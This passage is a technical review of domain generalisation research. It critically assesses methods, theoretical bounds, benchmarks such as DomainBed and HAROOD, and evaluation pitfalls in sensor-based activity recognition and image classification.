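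Haoliang Li, Sinno Jialin Pan and colleagues tried to reduce this kind of overfitting in *Domain Generalization with Adversarial Feature Learning* (2018). They use an autoencoder, in which one network, the encoder, compresses each input into a code and another reconstructs the input from it. An MMD penalty makes the codes from different sources alike. They also train a discriminator to distinguish the codes from random draws from a distribution chosen in advance, and train the encoder to make the two hard to tell apart. The codes then have to match the chosen distribution as well as one another, which leaves less room for quirks of the particular sources. But the encoder never trains on the target domain, so nothing guarantees that data from a sideways phone will produce codes that match that distribution, or that its walking data will be encoded near the walking data from the sources.

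Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, bounds the target error by the training error plus two terms. The first depends on how much the classifier's error changes when one source replaces another, and it shrinks as data accumulate. The second, for losses between 0 and 1, is 2√2 times the average Jensen–Shannon distance between source and target domains. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.83 for distributions with no overlap. Once the average passes about 0.35, the second term exceeds 1, the largest possible error, and the bound becomes uninformative. Zheng writes that "there is nothing we can do about this term", because no target data are available during training.

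Guarantees become possible if the domains are a random sample from a larger population. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, ask how many domains a learner must see to find a classifier with error of at most τ on nearly all domains, including new ones. They assume that some available classifier has error of at most τ − α on every domain. The answer depends on the domain shattering dimension, which is the size of the largest set of domains where, for every way of splitting the set into two groups, some classifier has error below τ − α on one group and above τ on the other. When this dimension is large, low error on a few domains is weak evidence of low error on the rest.

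Dwork and colleagues prove that this dimension is at most proportional to d log(1/α), where d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier on 1,000 random features, d is 1,001, so with α = 0.1 the bound is about 2,300 times an unspecified constant. The activity datasets in the 2017 paper have four to nine people each. The bound is for the worst case, and the dimension can be as low as 1 if all the domains are similar enough. Still, theory alone gives little reason to expect that eight people are enough.

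Dwork and colleagues analyse a learner that minimises the error on the worst source domain, because an average can hide failures. An average error of 25 per cent could come from a classifier that is always right in three-quarters of the domains and always wrong in the rest.

Extra domains help only if one classifier can perform acceptably in every domain. In the 150-steps example, any shared label is wrong at least 80 per cent of the time in one of the two domains, however many others the learner has seen. Zhu and colleagues argue that common image benchmarks meet this condition. A sketch and a photograph of a dog have the same label, so knowing the style can't lower the best achievable error.

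### Shortcuts and unfamiliar inputs

Erfani returned to features that work only on the training data in *Be Persistent* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2024), a paper on shortcut learning. In shortcut learning, a neural network learns an unintended rule because it is easier than the intended one. If every cow in the training images stands on grass, for example, the network may learn to detect grass. *Be Persistent* argues that shortcuts contribute to failures under domain shift, adversarial vulnerability and bias, and that one diagnostic tool might therefore detect all three.

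The researchers use their tool to look for groups of neurons that are active together. They run many inputs through a network, record every neuron's activity, and define the distance between two neurons as one minus the correlation of their activities. They then connect every pair of neurons whose distance is below a threshold, and gradually raise the threshold. A loop of connected neurons appears at one threshold and fills in at a higher one, and the difference between the two is the loop's persistence. The researchers expect shortcuts to produce unusually persistent loops.

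In one experiment they trained 70 networks on ordinary images and 70 on each of several "unlearnable" versions of the same images. The unlearnable versions contain tiny perturbations, designed to protect personal data, which a network learns instead of the content. Average persistence differed significantly between the ordinary networks and each unlearnable group. In another experiment they compared, on ten facial attributes, ordinary networks with networks trained by an existing method for reducing gender bias. The less biased networks had lower average persistence for all ten. For blond hair, it fell from 0.138 to 0.088, while accuracy on the group they classified least accurately rose from 55 to 78 per cent. For "young", average persistence fell only from 0.095 to 0.089, well within the spread between training runs.

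Dolatabadi and colleagues caution that the raw measure is not calibrated, so it can't be used to compare different models directly. It is also slow to compute, which makes it hard to use during training. Neither experiment tested a network on a new domain, so the link to distribution shift still rests on analogy.

A system can also respond to unfamiliar data by detecting it and withholding a prediction. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2025), which Erfani co-wrote, studies this for training sets in which some classes are common and others rare. Detectors tend to confuse rare classes with unknown ones. In skin cancer screening, for instance, a system must tell a rare but known type of lesion from an unknown type.

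Their method takes image features from a network already trained on other data and adjusts that network's internal statistics to the new training set. It then links each image to its most similar neighbours in a graph, and another network combines each image's features with those of its neighbours. Training also uses a separate set of outlier images, for which the model learns to spread its confidence evenly over all classes. At test time, the method treats an image as unfamiliar if the model has low confidence in every class.

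The researchers set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of familiar images, then measure how many unfamiliar ones it accepts by mistake. With ten known classes, the rate was 10.6 per cent, compared with 23.2 for the best alternative. With 100 classes, it was 50.3 per cent, compared with 58.9. On the much larger ImageNet-LT dataset, the detector wrongly accepted 82.4 per cent of unfamiliar images, and a simpler nearest-neighbour method did better at 78.1.

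Detecting an unfamiliar input is a different task from classifying it correctly. Udayangani and colleagues define out-of-distribution inputs as those whose true label is not among the known classes. If a classifier knows only walking, sitting and cycling, rowing is out of distribution, and the best response is to withhold a label. When a new person walks, the correct label is known even if the readings look strange. A detector that rejects those readings avoids a mistake but gives the user no answer, whereas domain generalisation aims to label them as walking.

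A detector can also accept an input that the classifier then mislabels. In Nguyen and colleagues' example, the transformed points of both domains fill the same circle evenly. A detector that receives only those points cannot detect the change, even though the classifier mislabels every point from the second domain.

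## What tests on unseen people and devices show

Researchers usually use a leave-one-source-out test to check whether a classifier works on new people. With eight volunteers, they train on seven, measure accuracy on the eighth, and repeat until they have left out each volunteer once. The average of the eight results estimates the classifier's accuracy on a ninth person.

A simpler test pools everyone's records and sets aside a random fifth. This hides the failure because everyone in the test set is also in the training set, so the classifier has learned how they walk and wear the phone. At 25 readings a second, neighbouring records are also nearly identical, so most test readings have a close copy in the training set, and a nearest-neighbour classifier can score well by finding it. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, cite drops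 of up to about 40 per cent on unseen users or datasets and note that random splits often hide them.

Testing on people left out of training reveals only the kinds of difference that exist between people in the dataset. Calatrava-Nicolás trained networks on recordings from sensors placed by an expert. On unseen people, one network scored 0.77 out of 1 with expert placement but 0.51 when the wearers placed the sensors themselves. The spread of the scores rose from 0.12 to 0.37, which suggests that self-placement hardly mattered for some people but made recognition much worse for others.

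### Results for ESRand and the landmark method

IJCAI's 2016 list of accepted papers, *25th International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the ESRand paper's original title as "Elliptical Summary Randomisation for Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition". The published title is broader, but the only task on which Erfani and colleagues claim to outperform earlier methods is activity recognition.

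Their 2017 experiments don't test that claim, because ESRand is not among the baselines. ESRand needs at least d + 1 samples per source, which could explain its absence from the image tests. That requirement is a less convincing explanation for its absence from the sensor tests, because each person in one of those datasets supplied 19,000 samples.

In 2017 Erfani and colleagues ran tests on four sensor datasets: Daily and Sports Activities (8 people, 19 activities), Heterogeneity Activity Recognition (9 people, 6 activities), Opportunity (4 people, 5 activities) and PAMAP2 (8 people, 13 activities). They held out one person at a time for testing. Although the paper's introduction is about differences between devices, none of the sensor tests held out a device.

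The image tests treated each of four collections as a domain: Caltech-101, LabelMe, SUN09 and PASCAL VOC2007. The classifier had to recognise birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people in the collection left out of training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a linear SVM as the final classifier throughout.

| Method | Daily and Sports | Heterogeneity | Opportunity | PAMAP2 | Sensor average | Image average |
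|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 94.67 | 84.68 | 88.86 | 96.08 | 91.10 | 67.16 |
| Contractive autoencoder | 93.68 | 83.15 | 86.35 | 96.53 | 89.93 | 67.36 |
| Plain linear SVM | 86.15 | 73.95 | 71.42 | 83.21 | 78.68 | 59.53 |
| DICA | 87.18 | 63.31 | 74.42 | 82.44 | 76.84 | 64.03 |

The landmark method beat the plain SVM by about 12 points on sensors and 8 on images. Erfani and colleagues take the gap as evidence that their method reduces distribution bias, but the contractive autoencoder's results make that doubtful. This autoencoder has a penalty on how much its code changes when the input changes slightly. It ignores which source an example came from, so it does not try to make the domains alike. It still achieved about 11 of the 12 points on sensors and scored slightly higher than the landmark method on images. DICA, which tries to make the domains alike, averaged less than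 the plain SVM on sensors.

Part of the landmark method's advantage may come from its random cosine features, which let a linear classifier draw curved boundaries in the original data. A plain linear SVM can't do this. Training the same SVM on the random features of all examples, without selecting landmarks, would show how much the landmarks add, but the paper doesn't include this comparison. Curved boundaries probably don't explain the whole gap, since a nearest-neighbour classifier also draws them and averaged only 75.94 per cent on sensors.

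The researchers checked their results with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on eight comparisons, one per sensor dataset or image collection. The test ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks of the comparisons each method won. Against the contractive autoencoder, with linear classifiers for both, the landmark method won five comparisons and 25 of the 36 rank points. The p-value was 0.38, so two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven 38 per cent of the time. Two older domain generalisation methods lost all eight comparisons, which gives p = 2/2⁸ = 0.0078, the lowest value possible with eight results. The paper reports the same value for a basic autoencoder, although that autoencoder is ahead on SUN09 in the paper's own accuracy table. Correcting this raises p to about 0.016, which is still significant.

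The landmark method has a clearer advantage over the contractive autoencoder in training speed. On the Opportunity dataset, the two had similar training times up to about 5,000 records, but beyond that the landmark method's time grew more slowly. On images, it was about twice as fast even with few records.

### What the tuning leaves uncertain

Erfani and colleagues used a grid search to choose each method's settings, such as the kernel's bandwidth or the number of random features. They tried combinations of values and kept the one that did best on a validation set, but they don't state whose data that set contained.

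If the validation data included records from the person left out, those records influenced the choice of settings, and the scores overstate accuracy on a new person. If the validation data was a random share of the training people's records, the search favoured settings that work on people already in the training data. Leaving out a second person for validation would come closest to the real task. The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the scores, since all of them went through the same search. But a method with many settings gains more from information about the left-out person than one with few, such as the plain nearest-neighbour classifier, whose number of neighbours was fixed at one.

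The paper's reporting raises some smaller doubts. It names the area under the ROC curve as its measure, but the tables give accuracy. It also describes the figures as averages over ten folds without explaining how the folds relate to leaving out each of four to nine people.

### Ordinary training as the baseline

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training on the pooled data of all sources. It looks for the classifier f with the lowest average loss ℓ over all n examples, regardless of where they came from:

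$$\min_f\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common test for domain generalisation on images, because researchers had been using different networks, data splits and amounts of tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compares ERM with eight specialised methods on seven datasets under the same conditions. Carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the alternatives and improved on all earlier published results, with an average accuracy of 67.0 per cent. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a proposed method is incomplete without a procedure for choosing its settings. By that standard, the 2017 paper's unspecified validation set is a serious gap.

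VLCS, one of DomainBed's datasets, comes from the same four image collections that Erfani and colleagues used. ERM scored 77.4 per cent on it, about ten points above the landmark method's 2017 average. The comparison is unfair to the landmark method, because DomainBed trained a whole modern network while Erfani and colleagues trained a classifier on fixed features from an older network.

ERM is still hard to beat on images. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares it with a method that rescales a network's features, and ERM was ahead by 0.8 to 3.0 points on all four benchmarks, including VLCS. Four benchmarks are too few to establish a difference with the paper's exact test. The test uses all 16 ways of assigning plus and minus signs to the four differences. Two of these, all plus and all minus, are as extreme as one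 side winning all four, so the p-value can't fall below 2/16, or 0.125.

### Activity recognition since 2025

*HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2025) was the first equivalent of DomainBed for sensor data with the same range. It compared 16 methods on six datasets and tested four kinds of shift: a new person, a new sensor position on the body, a new dataset and a later time period. Lu, Zhu and Wang ran each method with both a convolutional network and a transformer, and trained 88,320 networks in all.

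No method performed best in every setting. ERM++, an improved form of ordinary training, ranked first overall with convolutional networks but 14th with transformers. LAG and DDLearn, two specialised methods designed for activity recognition, ranked 12th and 15th with convolutional networks, well below what the results in their original papers suggested. Lu and Wang co-wrote both papers, so unfamiliarity with the methods probably does not explain the gap. They suggest the cause may be the changes they made to fit every method into one codebase.

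On Daily and Sports Activities, however, the results favour Erfani's general approach. When the targets were new people, 13 of the 15 alternatives beat ERM, which had an F1 score of 80.1. F1 combines the share of an activity's windows that the classifier finds with how often its labels for that activity are right. The best three methods were CORAL at 84.3, LAG at 84.0 and one with an MMD penalty at 83.8, and all three align the features of different sources.

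When the target was a new sensor position in the same dataset, ERM had the highest accuracy, even though a new position looks like a larger change than a new person and alignment might be expected to help most where the domains differ most. The MMD of the raw readings is a poor guide to when alignment will help, because a routine preprocessing choice determines whether the positions are much further apart than the people. With readings rescaled to between 0 and 1, as in the 2017 paper, the average MMD was 0.73 between positions and 0.29 between people. With readings rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the values were 0.027 and 0.025.

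Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Deconfounding Causal Inference through Two-Branch Framework with Early-Forking*, report a stronger result for new people, positions and datasets. Their network has separate branches for features that depend on the activity and features that depend on the person or device, with a penalty to keep the two independent. They write that it significantly outperforms eleven other methods on benchmarks that include Daily and Sports Activities, but acknowledge that ERM beats most specialised methods under rigorous evaluation. Given what happened to LAG and DDLearn, this result needs to be tested in someone else's codebase.

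These scores can't be compared with those of 2017, even on the same dataset, because the tests were set up differently. Lu and colleagues leave people out in pairs, so they train on six people where Erfani and colleagues trained on seven, and they classify five-second windows of 125 readings. The plain linear SVM's 86 per cent accuracy on Daily and Sports Activities in 2017 therefore doesn't show that it is a better model than ERM with a neural network, which had an F1 score of 80 on that dataset in HAROOD.

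The data differ too. The full dataset has 1,140,000 readings, or 7,500 for each person and activity, which is five minutes at 25 readings a second. Erfani and colleagues used the first 1,000 samples. If a sample is a single reading, as their description of the datasets suggests, that is only the first 40 seconds, and people's movements probably vary less in that time than over five minutes.

HAROOD also gives a rough idea of how much the 2017 tuning could matter. Choosing settings by their accuracy on the target domain, which is impossible in practice, raised accuracy by nearly two points. That is larger than the gap between the landmark method and the contractive autoencoder on sensors, but much smaller than the 12-point lead over the plain SVM.

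Napoli and Borin's study is larger still, with 410,400 training runs on smartphone data. It covers four network designs and two kinds of shift, to a new dataset and to a new position on the body. Plain ERM averaged about 68 per cent on new datasets and 48 per cent on new positions. None of the 12 alternative training objectives, including CORAL, was significantly better than ERM on either kind of shift.

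Combinations did better than this. For new datasets, the best one paired ERM++ with a network that adjusts its filters to each input, and added 2.9 points. For new positions, the same pair with an extra pretraining stage added 4.9 points. Much of the improvement from the best combinations came from distinguishing between walking, running, and climbing or descending stairs. Correct recognition of walking downstairs rose by 11 points, while recognition of sitting and standing changed less.

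Napoli and Borin also examined how to choose which version of a network to keep. They tested each network every 100 training steps and kept the version that was most accurate on held-out people from the source domains, then compared it with the version that was best on the target. For combinations of three components, the version they kept beat plain ERM by an average of 2.0 points on new positions, while the best version would have beaten it by 7.6. On new datasets, the gains were 2.3 and 4.3 points. Training often produced a network that handled the new domain better than the one they kept, but they couldn't identify it from accuracy on the source domains.

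### Pretrained models

Even the 2017 image experiments relied on pretraining, because Erfani and colleagues took their features from DeCAF, a network that other researchers had trained on the large ImageNet collection. Pretraining lets a model learn from far more data than the labelled sources contain, and some of that data may resemble the target.

For motion sensors, more data from elsewhere has not reliably helped. Napoli and Borin tested a method that pretrains a network, without labels, to match two descriptions of the same window, as a signal over time and as a set of frequencies. Pretraining on the source domains raised accuracy on new positions by 1.9 points. Across all the settings they tried, pretraining on a separate phone dataset did worse than pretraining on the sources, for both new positions and new datasets.

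Lu and colleagues also gave sensor readings to a general language model, gpt-oss-120b, through a prompting method called HARGPT. It scored about 5 per cent on each of two groups of unseen people, compared with 67 and 65 per cent for a small network trained with ERM. The dataset has 12 activities, so random guessing would score about 8 per cent. The test covered one prompting method and one 2025 model, and stronger models have appeared since.

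Web-scale pretraining casts doubt on the leave-one-source-out test for image models. OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with captions, using hundreds of millions of pairs collected from the web, which probably included many sketches. An engineer who adapts CLIP to photographs and paintings and then tests it on sketches has excluded sketches only from the last stage of training.

In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025), Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested CLIP models on image styles missing from their training data. They built two training sets from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images: one of natural photographs and one of renditions such as drawings and paintings. The models were much less accurate on the missing styles than models that had trained on them, and the researchers concluded that such training examples account for a significant part of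 CLIP's apparent ability to generalise. A high score on held-out sketches is therefore evidence of generalisation to a new domain only if the pretraining data contained no sketches.
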